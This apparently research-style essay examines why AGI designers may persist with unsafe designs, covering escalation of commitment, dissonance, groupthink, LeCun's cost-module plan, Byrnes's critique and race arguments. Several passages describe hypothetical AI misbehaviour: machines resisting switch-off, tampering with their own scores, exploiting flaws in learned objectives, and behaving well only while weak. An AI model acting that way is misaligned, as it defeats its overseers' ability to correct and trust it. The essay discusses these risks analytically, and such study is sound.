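If people continue in order to avoid admitting a mistake, those who made the original choice should be the most reluctant to stop. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested this with 240 business students who played a company's financial officer. Some of them gave $10 million to one of the company's two divisions, while others learned that a previous officer had made that choice. They all saw five years of results and then divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had chosen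 a division themselves and then seen it do badly gave it the most money. Researchers call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it or have invested in it.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment online with 400 people and almost the same materials. On average, people gave the earlier choice these amounts out of the $20 million:

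| How the division had done | They had chosen it themselves | Another officer had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Well | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| Badly | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

Responsibility still made a difference, but it mattered no more after a failure than after a success. People also put more money into successes than into failures, the reverse of what Staw found. Even those who had picked the failing division gave it less than half of the new money.

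A simpler explanation than self-justification fits this pattern. People who choose a division presumably think it is the better one, while many of those who inherit a choice would have chosen the other division. The choosers may later give their division more money because they still believe whatever first persuaded them, and this would apply whether it did well or badly. People whose choice succeeded had nothing to justify, yet they too favoured it, and by a wider margin. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* lists a preference for the original option as a separate cause of escalation, alongside personal responsibility.

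Other attempts to replicate Staw's result have been less successful. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek and colleagues (2021) tested 365 people, who simply invested more in the more promising projects. Dhanda and colleagues also repeated another team's study, in which people at a bus stop had bet that the bus would come soon and could keep or drop the bet. Among 568 participants, those who had made the bet themselves were no keener to keep it.

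Participants in most of these experiments only imagine making a decision. According to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, hardly any experiments have tested personal responsibility when the choice has real consequences. A student who has spent ten minutes in charge of an imaginary division has little to defend. The effect could be far stronger in a designer who has spent fifteen years on one architecture, or the designer's knowledge of the subject could weaken it.

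### Evidence from real projects

Real cases have a different weakness, which is that it can be hard for an outsider to tell a wise commitment from a foolish one before the outcome is known. Sleesman and colleagues (2012) open their meta-analysis with several notorious examples, including the US government's rescue of the insurer AIG, which they say has some of the hallmarks of escalation. The government's commitment grew from $85 billion to $172 billion while officials doubted that the company could repay it. In December 2012, however, the US Treasury sold its last AIG shares and reported an overall profit of about $22.7 billion for the government.

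Staw (1981) raised this difficulty himself. He quotes a July 1965 memo warning the American government that it was more likely to be humiliated in Vietnam than to achieve its aims, then asks whether such stories reveal a regular error in human decisions or whether people reconstruct them that way afterwards. Anyone who collects cases of scientists clinging to doomed ideas will have the same problem, because we remember the warnings that came true.

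Software projects are closer to AGI research than insurance or war are. For *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Mark Keil, Joan Mann and Arun Rai surveyed professional auditors of information systems and estimated that 30% to 40% of software projects escalate to some degree. Of the explanations they compared, nearness to completion best distinguished escalated projects from the rest. People seem to continue because they think they are almost finished. The auditors were describing past projects, so knowing how a project ended may have influenced their answers.

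Conlon (1993) describes an experiment by Howard Garland in which people became steadily more willing to continue a project the more money had already been spent on it. But a project that has used more of its budget is usually closer to completion, which may be a sensible reason to continue, so sunk costs may not fully explain the result. Nobody knows how close an AGI design is to completion. The designer's best argument for continuing is that little work remains, and often the only estimate of the remaining work is his own.

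### When it is reasonable to carry on

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue that people often have good reason to take past spending into account. It may help them predict what lies ahead, abandoning a project may damage their reputation, and they may have too little time or money left to pursue the alternative.

The point about information is less obvious than the other two. Suppose a research problem has a 50% chance of being soluble and, if it is, the solution is equally likely to come in each of the next ten years. The chance of success in the first year is 5%. After five years of failure, the designer should have lowered the chance that the problem is soluble from 50% to 33%. But if it is soluble, the answer must come in one of the five remaining years, so his chance of success in the sixth year is a fifth of 33%, or nearly 7%. Although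 he is now more pessimistic about the problem, the next year of work is more likely to succeed than the first was. If the work was worth starting, it is worth continuing until the end of the tenth year, when he should stop.

A critic who sees only that the designer has failed for five years and asked for a sixth year will think him irrational. But the calculation depends on the ten-year limit, and if the designer extends that limit each time he approaches it, the calculation no longer justifies continuing.

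Concern for reputation can push a researcher either to abandon a design or to keep it. A laboratory that drops projects at the first difficulty will struggle to recruit people for long ones, and a researcher who changes direction every year may never master anything. A designer can therefore have sound professional reasons to persist with a design he privately doubts, but those reasons have no bearing on whether the design is safe. Science may also benefit from having some stubborn researchers, but that does not show that any particular one is reasoning well.

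### What helps people to stop

Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several remedies in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992). They found that people put less into a losing course if they had set minimum targets beforehand and agreed to reconsider if they missed them. It also helped to tell people that others would judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out.

Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) asked participants for a smaller commitment, which was to plan in advance to stop and deliberate when they reached a critical point. Participants did not have to decide beforehand what they would conclude. In three experiments, one with a standard escalation task and two with a poker-based task, these plans made people less likely to stick to a failing course after new information arrived.

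The hard part for an AGI designer is finding a target that the design could miss. Yudkowsky worried that, under Hibbard's proposal, a weak machine would behave well for as long as it had no better option. A flaw of that kind would never trigger a rule such as "we will stop if the prototype misbehaves". A more useful rule would be based on an early sign that critics and designers both expect to see if the critics are right, such as the prototype tampering with its own score when it easily can. Designers may find it harder to agree with critics on such a test than to stop when the prototype fails it.

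Bringing in a new decision-maker may reduce attachment to a failing project, but the figures from Dhanda and colleagues suggest that it also reduces support for successful ones. Newcomers gave a failing division $1.42 million less than its original backers did, and a successful division $2.47 million less. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to repeat Staw's study, lists a 2022 test of changing who is responsible and classes the outcome as mixed.

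Outsiders may also be swayed by sunk costs. When Arkes and Blumer told the story of the half-built plane about a fictional company instead of "you", the share of people in favour of finishing it fell from 85% to 64%, which was still a majority.

### Cognitive dissonance

Sunk costs are what a person has spent, while professional identity is who he has become through what he has said and done in front of others. The classic theory here is cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger set out in 1957. He proposed that people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs, or a belief and an action, conflict, and that this discomfort drives them to change something. Past actions are hard to change, so people often change the belief. A designer who has told funders for years that his approach is safe, and then meets a strong objection, could relieve the discomfort by deciding that the objection is weak.

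Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people say or write something they don't believe, like the students whom Festinger and Carlsmith induced to praise a boring task. Later researchers usually had students write an essay against their own opinion. They told some students they could refuse and simply instructed the others to write. According to the theory as it developed, only those told they could refuse should change their minds, because the others can tell themselves they had no choice.

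Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran by far the largest test of this. They modelled it on a 1983 experiment that had found an enormous effect with ten people in each group. 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people. In most laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees, one free to refuse and the other not, while a third group wrote about an unrelated topic.

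The students who were free to refuse rated their freedom at 6.5 on a nine-point scale, against 4.4 for those who simply received instructions. Both groups became more favourable to the policy by almost the same amount, 1.00 point and 0.97 points respectively. Students who wrote about something else also became more favourable, by 0.47 points. Writing the arguments therefore shifted opinion by about half a point, whether or not the writer had a choice.

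Vaidis and colleagues see some support here for Festinger's original idea, which was about inconsistency rather than choice. Students who had argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the rest. But the most uncomfortable students ended up the least keen on the policy, the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort had caused the change. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, which Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out.

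Self-persuasion would apply fairly directly to designers. A designer has to argue for his design when he writes grant proposals, gives talks and answers critics, and on this evidence producing arguments can make a person believe them slightly more, even if he isn't trying to protect his pride. The same applies to a critic who has written many essays about why the design will fail. However, the students began by opposing the policy, while a designer already believes in his work, so his belief may have less room to grow stronger.

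### The flood that did not come

The theory's other main support is the book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it came. Neither the flood nor the saucers appeared. According to the book, the committed members came out more convinced than before, and the group, which had avoided publicity, began to look for converts. People have told the story ever since to explain why believers don't give up when the facts go against them.

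Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, went through Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found a different story. The group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two most important followers, had written to editors and publishers about the prophecy, and the group was planning a book. The group broke up soon after the flood failed to come. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prediction.

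The researchers also took part in what they were observing. Martin's circle treated Riecken, a psychologist pretending to be a believer, as a spiritual figure and called him "Brother Henry". On the decisive night, Riecken told Laughead that his own faith was failing and asked for help. To comfort him, Laughead gave a speech that vividly expressed both sunk cost and identity, saying "I've cut every bridge" and "I can't afford to doubt".

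Kelly concludes that the book's authors knew their central claims were false. Baggio and Amouroux (2026), in *When Criticism Fails*, reply that Kelly has not shown this. They accept that the book may distort what happened, but they find several places in the notes where Riecken declined to act as a prophet. They read his behaviour that night as a lapse by a tired and irritated man at four in the morning. They point out that people with a strong theory can read ambiguous events in its favour without being dishonest. Neither side now offers the book as good evidence that a failed prediction strengthens belief. Kelly also lists several later studies of groups whose prophecies failed, and in most of them the group lost members, conviction or enthusiasm.

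Kelly's evidence is also incomplete. He infers that Laughead and his wife gave up the prophecy because they stopped promoting it, but he found no record that they ever formally recanted, so they may have gone on believing it privately. The record does show that Martin and the Laugheads stopped promoting the failed prediction but kept the world view behind it. They still believed in alien messages and went on studying them in Latin America. A researcher can do something similar by giving up one AGI design after an objection and starting on another that rests on the same assumption.

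The book had also influenced people who write about AI risk. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post on a web forum about rationality, points out that Yudkowsky used it as a source for his essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. The essay proposes that when events go against a group, the doubters leave first, and the remaining members are more extreme on average. This mechanism does not depend on Festinger's book. If five of ten researchers are 90% confident in a design and the other five are 50% confident, their average confidence is 70%. If four of the doubters resign, the average among those who stay is 83%, although nobody has become more confident. Average confidence in a laboratory's approach can therefore rise without any of its members deceiving themselves.

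Little direct evidence about identity remains. People who argue for a position move slightly towards it, and people who made a choice favour it slightly more than people who inherited it from someone else, though both findings can be explained without pride. Yoshua Bengio has described his identity as an obstacle to taking the risks of AI seriously, but one person's recollection doesn't show how common this is.

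### How denial can spread through a group

A designer rarely works alone, and his colleagues' beliefs may affect how much he wants to know. The economist Roland Bénabou built a model of this in *Groupthink* (2013). Each member of a group decides whether to put effort into a shared project, and receives:

payoff = θ × [α × e + (1 − α) × E]

Here θ is the value of the project, which may be good or bad. The member's own effort, e, is 1 if he works on the project and 0 if he doesn't, and E is the average effort of the others. The number α is the share of the outcome that depends on him. In a large organisation α is small, so the outcome depends mostly on the others.

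Bénabou then assumes that people care about their expectations as well as their results, because they have to live with hope or dread in the meantime. Someone who learns that the project is bad can accept the news and stop working, or push it out of mind and carry on. In a simplified version, where denial works completely and future payoffs count in full, he gains this much by denying it:

gain from denial = s × [H − (1 − α) × x × L] + α × L − c − m

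H is the project's value if it is good, L is its value if it is bad, and s is the weight he gives to how the future feels. The fraction of his colleagues in denial is x, the burden of his effort is c, and the burden of keeping the bad news out of mind is m. The term in square brackets is the difference between the future he can believe in if he denies the news and the one he must face if he accepts it.

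Suppose that H is 10, L is −10, α is 0.2, s is 0.5, c is 2 and m is 3. If nobody else is in denial, his gain from denial is 5 − 2 − 2 − 3 = −2, so he is better off facing the facts. If everybody else is in denial, his gain is 9 − 2 − 2 − 3 = +2, so he is better off not knowing. Knowing the truth is more painful in the second case because his colleagues will press on and hurt him whatever he does, and it is no more useful to him. The same group could therefore settle into a state where everybody faces the facts or one where everybody denies them, and if everybody denies them, each person ends up with −10 instead of 0.

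Denial spreads like this only if the others' mistake harms him, a case Bénabou calls "mutually assured delusion". Suppose instead that L is +2, so a disappointing project still does its members a little good but doesn't repay the effort. The gain from denial is then 0.4 if he is the only one in denial and −0.4 if everyone else is in denial too. Their misplaced enthusiasm now benefits him slightly, so he can bear to know the truth. In Bénabou's full model, people can also suspect that they have been suppressing bad news, which limits how far they can fool themselves.

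A laboratory building a flawed AGI design would fit the harmful case well, because the danger would reach everyone who works there and one employee could do little about it by stopping. But the model is an argument about incentives and offers no evidence that any actual laboratory fits this case. It also assumes that people change their beliefs to feel more comfortable. The experiment on imaginary tax rises found no sign of that, and the better political experiments found only a modest bias.

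### Shares in the company

By late 2026 some AI researchers have a lot of money at stake, including the Anthropic employees whom Bengio's CBS interviewer described as newly rich. The value of their shares depends on the company's future, so it isn't a sunk cost. For example, an employee with $4 million of stock might expect its price to halve if the company drops its main design, which would cost him $2 million. Taking that loss into account isn't a mistake about past spending, though the public might well prefer that he ignore it.

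If those employees do acknowledge the danger, as the interviewer said, they are not in denial in Bénabou's sense. In his model, people who accept the bad news stop working. These employees have accepted at least some of it and kept working, so something else must keep them there, possibly the money.

Shares could still encourage denial in others, because they tie a person's wealth to what all his colleagues do. But an employee who hears bad news about the company can sell his shares once the rules allow it, which makes the news easier to believe. He can't escape a catastrophe that way, so on Bénabou's account, fear of what the technology might do could distort his judgment more than his shares do.

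An employee's stake in a design affects how much his opinion should count as evidence, but it doesn't tell an outsider whether the design is safe. Suppose an outsider thinks a design is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An independent engineer would call it safe in 90% of cases where it is, and in 30% of cases where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her approval should raise the outsider's confidence that the design is safe from 50% to 75%. An employee with shares would call it safe in 99% of cases where it is, but also in 80% of cases where it isn't. His ratio is about 1.24, so his approval should raise the outsider's confidence only to about 55%. His approval is still weak evidence that the design is safe, so it would be a mistake to count it as evidence of danger.

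His criticism, however, would be stronger evidence than the independent engineer's. On the same figures, he calls a safe design unsafe 1% of the time and an unsafe design unsafe 20% of the time, a ratio of 1 to 20. His warning should therefore lower the outsider's confidence that the design is safe from 50% to about 5%. The same warning from the engineer would lower it only to 12.5%.

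## How do designers argue that their approach already meets the safety goal?

Designers usually give critics reasons for believing that their approach meets the safety goal, and outsiders can check those reasons regardless of the designer's financial stake. Critics often suspect that the designer reached the conclusion first and found the reasons afterwards. A well-known experiment shows how easily people can do this, though it involved faces rather than machines.

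### Reasons for choices people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the decision. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

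People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including those they mentioned in interviews afterwards, the figure was no more than 26%. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down moments earlier. Some praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example by admiring the smile of a woman who looked solemn. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them as detailed, emotional and confident as the genuine ones.

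Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the later interviews ruled out embarrassment as the explanation. The effect also appeared when Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas that shoppers had chosen. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

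Designers who have spent years thinking and publishing about an architecture would notice if someone swapped it for another, so these experiments give no reason to assume that they invented their arguments. But the experiments do show that a fluent, confident explanation is poor evidence of why someone made a choice.

A reason that a designer finds after choosing a design may still be a good one. Suppose he adopted an architecture because his supervisor used it, and later noticed that it makes a system's goals easier to inspect. If it does, critics have to take that advantage into account.

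### Can rationalisation be useful?

Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that inventing reasons for one's own actions is useful on average. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or imitation, and evolution or experience has often made those actions sensible. His example is a baby who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If she then justifies pulling back by deciding that heights are dangerous, she gains a true belief that she can use the next time she makes a plan.

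An engineer might learn something from his own habits. He may have avoided a certain training method for years without knowing why, and make up a reason when a colleague asks. If the habit came from a long run of failed experiments, the reason may be partly right. But a habit reflects only the conditions that formed it. Nobody has worked with machines far more capable than people, so a designer who turns his instincts into a theory will produce one that describes weaker machines.

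Cushman accepts that rationalising makes things worse when the action was simply a mistake. Someone who wants cookies and knows they are in the kitchen might walk into the living room by accident. Deciding that the cookies must be in the living room would not help him get them. Cushman's theory also mainly concerns actions, and he says little about people who defend a belief, such as a designer who claims that his design is safe.

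Psychologists disagree about how strong the evidence for rationalisation is. In one common experiment, people choose between two things they have rated about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and afterwards rate the chosen one higher. But ratings are rough, and a person who gave both a 6 may have slightly preferred the toaster all along. That would explain both the choice and the later rating without any change of mind. Another experiment that Cushman cites avoids this problem by tricking people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between holidays in Greece and Thailand. Those who believed they had picked Greece came to like it more. Stafford thinks psychologists have overstated the evidence (*Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*).

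An outsider usually can't discover whether a designer's reasons came before or after his conclusion. He can ask whether they are any good.

### LeCun's built-in drives

A designer may reply that his design already contains the safeguard. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, takes this position. In 2022, as chief AI scientist at Meta, he published a plan for what he called autonomous machine intelligence.

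The machine in LeCun's plan has a world model, which predicts what will happen if the machine takes a given action. Another module, the actor, proposes sequences of actions. A cost module then gives a number to each state that the world model predicts, and the machine carries out the sequence with the lowest total:

cost of a plan = the sum of IC(s) + TC(s) over all predicted states s

IC is the intrinsic cost, which designers write and then fix permanently so that the machine cannot learn to change it. It combines several basic drives, and LeCun's suggestions include hunger, pain, curiosity and a liking for signs of joy in nearby people. TC is the critic, a network that learns from experience to predict how much intrinsic cost a state will lead to later. The machine needs the critic because it can't simulate the distant future step by step.

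Suppose a household robot can clear a table in one minute by pushing past a child, or in three minutes by waiting. If each minute carries a penalty of 1 and hurting a child carries a penalty of 100, the two plans total 101 and 3, so the robot waits. LeCun calls such a machine steerable because it can't decide to ignore its objectives. It chooses every action to lower its total penalty, and people decide what is penalised.

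### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, examined this plan in 2023. He first considered the drives of hunger, pain and curiosity. A machine with these drives can satisfy them by securing its power supply, preventing damage to itself and exploring where people don't want it to. It therefore has reasons to resist anyone who wants to switch it off or restrict it.

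He thought that removing the three drives would not solve the problem. The machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful goals create similar incentives, because a machine that aims to design a better solar cell will usually do better with more resources and no interruptions. He also did not think that treating the machine well would be enough. People who feel hunger and pain can be lovely colleagues, but most of them have a separate capacity for kindness, whereas a sociopath may return kindness only while it benefits them.

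The plan therefore depends on the drives that are supposed to make the machine care about people. LeCun described these in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work, and he invited LeCun to correct him. In Byrnes's version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and label each frame for signs such as human joy. Engineers then train a network to predict the labels, freeze it and place it inside the intrinsic cost module.

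Byrnes then imagined a machine that straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin, until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it. The frozen network might score this scene very highly. He guessed that some failure of this kind was pretty likely, though not necessarily this one, and he saw at least no strong reason in the plan to expect otherwise. The example resembles Yudkowsky's smiley faces, but Byrnes explained more fully how the error could arise.

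He found two weaknesses. The frozen network learned from ordinary scenes and may give absurd scores to strange ones. A machine that likes watching happy people might make its own films and find that a certain odd texture sends the score far above anything a real person produces. The critic has a similar weakness because it learned from plans the machine has already tried. Once the machine can invent new technology, it will consider plans unlike those, and the critic may badly misjudge some of them.

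The machine's search for low-cost plans is also a search for such errors, although nobody intended this. Suppose that one plan in a million is harmful but is mistakenly given a lower cost than any good plan. A weak planner that compares 100 plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one of these harmful plans. A planner that compares ten million is almost certain to find at least one, and will choose a harmful plan because its cost is lowest. Designers could test the weak planner for years without seeing the problem.

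One reader pointed out that Byrnes had got a detail wrong. In LeCun's plan, the intrinsic cost module reads s, the summary of the world that the perception and world-model modules produce, rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this raised another difficulty. The world model keeps learning, so its representation of a happy person may change, while the module that reads that representation has to stay fixed. He did not see how the two modules could keep working together.

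Byrnes thinks the human brain contains something like a good intrinsic cost, probably equivalent to hundreds or a few thousand lines of code, but that nobody yet knows what those lines are. He was working full-time on the question and encouraged LeCun to work on it too.

LeCun defended the general approach in later public statements. In May 2024 he wrote that nobody had even the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He said urgent calls to control superhuman AI were like someone in 1925 calling for controls on aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at near the speed of sound. In August 2025, commenting on Hinton's suggestion that AI needs something like maternal instincts, he again proposed hard-wiring machines so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, within guardrails. The main guardrails would be submission to humans and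 empathy, with many simple ones such as not running people over.

That would be a good answer to someone who feared that the machine might disregard its objectives. But Byrnes worries that it would pursue them very effectively, and that nobody knows how to write objectives on which a low cost always means that people are well. LeCun wants the machine to have empathy, but engineers still have to express empathy as a function of s.

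Pointing to a built-in safeguard is a good reply to a critic when the designer can write the safeguard down and show that it works in the case the critic raised. Lifts have brakes that grip the rails if the cable fails, and an engineer can test them by releasing the car. LeCun's supporters could similarly publish a candidate intrinsic cost and invite outsiders to search for terrible situations to which it assigns a low cost. If outsiders found some and the designers answered only that the machine has an intrinsic cost module, they would be defending the design without addressing the problem.

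The lack of detail in 2022 doesn't show that this had happened, because LeCun was sketching an early research plan. But Byrnes thought this detail could not wait. He argued that if biologists proposed to create an intelligent new species and wrote only a few phrases about whether it would care about people, they should halt the rest of the programme until they had settled that question.

### Patching the design

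If outsiders found a terrible situation that scored well and the designer added a term to penalise it, he might say that the patch answers the objection. Hibbard's two-layer model was a change of this kind, and engineers make most things safer in the same way.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker defends patching as a general approach to AI in a passage from Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* (2026). He compares it with aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. If metal fatigue destroys an engine, regulators require inspections for it. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for early signs of trouble. Decker expects AI to become safe the same way, and doubts that researchers can discover much of value before they have the actual systems to study.

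The blogger Scott Alexander answers with a story in which demons enslave Decker. They are slow and often not very bright, and they beat him when he makes mistakes or tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. They then decide to make millions of copies of him and his friends and give the copies superhuman strength. The demons believe they have fixed every problem they have seen. But they have only seen how he behaves while he is weaker than they are, and the beatings have given him no reason to wish them well.

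Decker's comparison leaves out an advantage that aviation has. A crash kills the people on board, but investigators survive to study the wreckage, and the next aeroplane cannot learn what they found. Patching works well for AI failures that people can see and survive. The two sides disagree about whether all the important failures will be of that kind.

An earlier Astral Codex Ten post by Alexander discusses a debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky compares trying to persuade people to arguing with inventors of perpetual motion machines. If a critic shows an inventor why a particular wheel won't keep turning, the inventor adds some pulleys or a waterwheel. Yudkowsky thinks AI safety researchers have mostly responded to his objections in the same way, when he wanted them to reconsider the whole approach.

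The comparison describes a real pattern but overstates the critic's case. A physicist can reject a new perpetual motion machine without examining it, because conservation of energy rules out every such machine. No theorem rules out safe AGI. A critic who has found flaws in five versions of a design has some reason to expect one in the sixth, but he still has to look for it. A designer who repairs the flaws that critics find may be doing ordinary engineering, and the fifth repair may work.

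One way to judge whether repairs are making progress is to have two teams look for flaws separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws and the other finds 8, with 4 on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, so it seems to catch about 40% of flaws. If its 8 flaws are about 40% of the total, there are about 20 in all. Together the teams have found 14, leaving about 6. If only one flaw were on both lists, the estimated total would be 80, with 63 still to find.

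In the first case, it makes sense to carry on patching. In the second, fixing all 17 known flaws does not show that the design is safe. The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, so it will be too low if some flaws appear only once the system is powerful, because both teams would miss them.

### Making it safe later

A designer may also accept that his system has no adequate safeguard yet and say that he will add one in time. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, defends a version of this argument in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). He argues that because companies release many successive models, they can improve their safeguards step by step along with them.

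The same article describes the argument of Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He believes people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. His reasons are that new models are very expensive and improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress so far has been smooth.

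Somebody could check these reasons, and much depends on them. Suppose each of ten successive models has a 10% chance of failing seriously. If 95% of such failures are survivable, the chance of at least one unsurvivable failure is about 5%. If only half are survivable, it is about 40%. The 40% figure might be closer to the truth if failures become harder to survive as models become more capable, so a good record with earlier models doesn't establish that later failures would be survivable.

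Companies have also said that some of the necessary methods do not exist. When Leike and Ilya Sutskever led an OpenAI team on this problem in 2023, they wrote that current techniques would not scale to superintelligence because people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) describes their plan to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and have it do the work. Leike still hopes for a model that does this research as well as people and which they can trust more than themselves. He considers this much easier than aligning a superhuman system directly.

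He acknowledges the problem. The plan replaces one question, whether people can align a superhuman machine, with the narrower question of whether they can trust a machine of roughly human ability to help. That is progress if the narrower question is easier to answer, but people would have to answer it before relying on the machine's work.

Postponing safety work is reasonable when designers can say what they are waiting to learn and at what point they will stop if they have not learned it. LeCun's comparison with early aircraft is strongest in this case, since nobody in 1925 could have written useful rules for jet engines. Promising to do the work later becomes merely a defence of the design when designers set no date or condition for it, or when they name a new stopping point each time a system passes the last one.

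### Goertzel and the missing proof

Ben Goertzel gave perhaps the fullest early reply from someone building an AGI. In 2010 he was working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that his company and the Singularity Institute had jointly funded. He had also held the title of director of research at the institute. After he wrote about OpenCog on his blog, many readers warned in the comments that he might kill everybody, and one compared going ahead without certainty to committing the Holocaust. He answered in an essay that is on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies.

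Goertzel rejected what he called the "Scary Idea", the view that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity but disputed that this was highly likely.

He also complained that he had not found a clear logical argument for the idea anywhere, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He asked readers to send him one and promised to revise the essay if they did. The complaint was fair, because Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter relied on analogies and thought experiments, and a designer can't answer premises that nobody has written down. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out a much fuller argument, but not until 2014.

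Goertzel wrote out the argument himself, with four premises: a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly; human values are fragile enough that a near miss would be disastrous; an AGI that reached a certain level of intelligence would fairly probably improve itself very rapidly; and such a takeoff would probably end badly unless the design was provably friendly.

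He found the claim about random minds plausible. He doubted that values are fragile, because they have changed greatly over history and taken many forms. He thought a rapid takeoff was possible but very unlikely before a machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong view on whether a takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI would turn out well.

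Goertzel insisted that showing something frightening is possible is very different from showing it is likely. This is a good answer to a critic who claims near certainty, but it does less to justify going ahead. Suppose somebody thinks a rapid takeoff has a 40% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 40% chance of being disastrous. He should reject the Scary Idea, because he puts the chance of disaster by this route at only 16%, but he should still be very worried. Goertzel gave no figures of his own and said he did not know how to estimate the odds of a takeoff, so his essay does not rule out a risk of that size.

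He also doubted that anybody could prove an AGI safe. Such a proof would depend on current physics, which may change, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody has. He suspected that any practical, highly intelligent system would be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own GOLEM design came closer to provable safety but needed far too much computing power to build.

If Goertzel was right, neither side could prove its case, and both had to decide what to do without proof. "Nobody has proved that it will fail" is then a useful reply only to someone who claims to have such a proof. A designer is using it merely as a defence if he treats the lack of a proof of danger as evidence of safety, or holds critics to a standard of rigour that his own case for safety does not meet. Goertzel did neither, and said openly that the risks were real and unknown.

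He proposed to build simple AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics and intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, and might decide to pause. The plan depends on his belief that early systems will not suddenly take off, which is at least a definite prediction. But the option to pause is hard to reconcile with the end of the essay, where he says that the human race will not voluntarily halt technological progress whatever he does. If that is true, a pause may not be possible even if the theory shows that one is needed. He could answer that strong experimental evidence might persuade people to stop where a speculative argument would not.

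### A rival will build it anyway

Goertzel's remark that nobody will halt progress is a form of another familiar reply, that refusing to build a dangerous system achieves nothing because someone else will build it. This can be a good reason to go ahead, but it has no bearing on whether the design is safe, which the designer still needs to know to use it.

Suppose a designer thinks his own system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A rival has a 90% chance of building a system of its own, and that system would have a 30% chance of causing one. If the designer stops, the risk is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. If he goes ahead and his success prevents the rival from building anything, the risk is 20%, so he should go ahead. But if both systems exist and can fail independently, the risk is

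1 − 0.8 × 0.73 = 0.416

or about 42%. He has made things worse, even though his system is safer than the rival's. Going ahead helps only if it stops the rival or makes the rival more careful. With these figures, it would have to reduce the chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe from 30% to below 10%.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "race to the top" in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He says that a company that shows how to build AI responsibly raises the standard for the whole industry, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best. This differs from arguing that a rival will build AI anyway, because Amodei claims that Anthropic changes what its rivals do.

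Amodei offers evidence that the company makes sacrifices for safety. It had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Calvin lists counterevidence, including the company's enormous purchases of computing power and its decision to drop a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defends that decision by saying the company needed flexibility. But the argument depends on how much more careful rivals have become, which neither Amodei's evidence nor Calvin's measures.

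Someone who continues only because his rivals would continue anyway should welcome a rule that binds them all. If he opposed every such rule, or carried on after his rivals had stopped, his appeal to what rivals would do would be only a defence. The evidence about Anthropic is mixed on this test. In June 2026, Amodei publicly called for the government to have the power to block model releases, but Calvin objects that the bill Anthropic later drafted would make such a power very hard to use.

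### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

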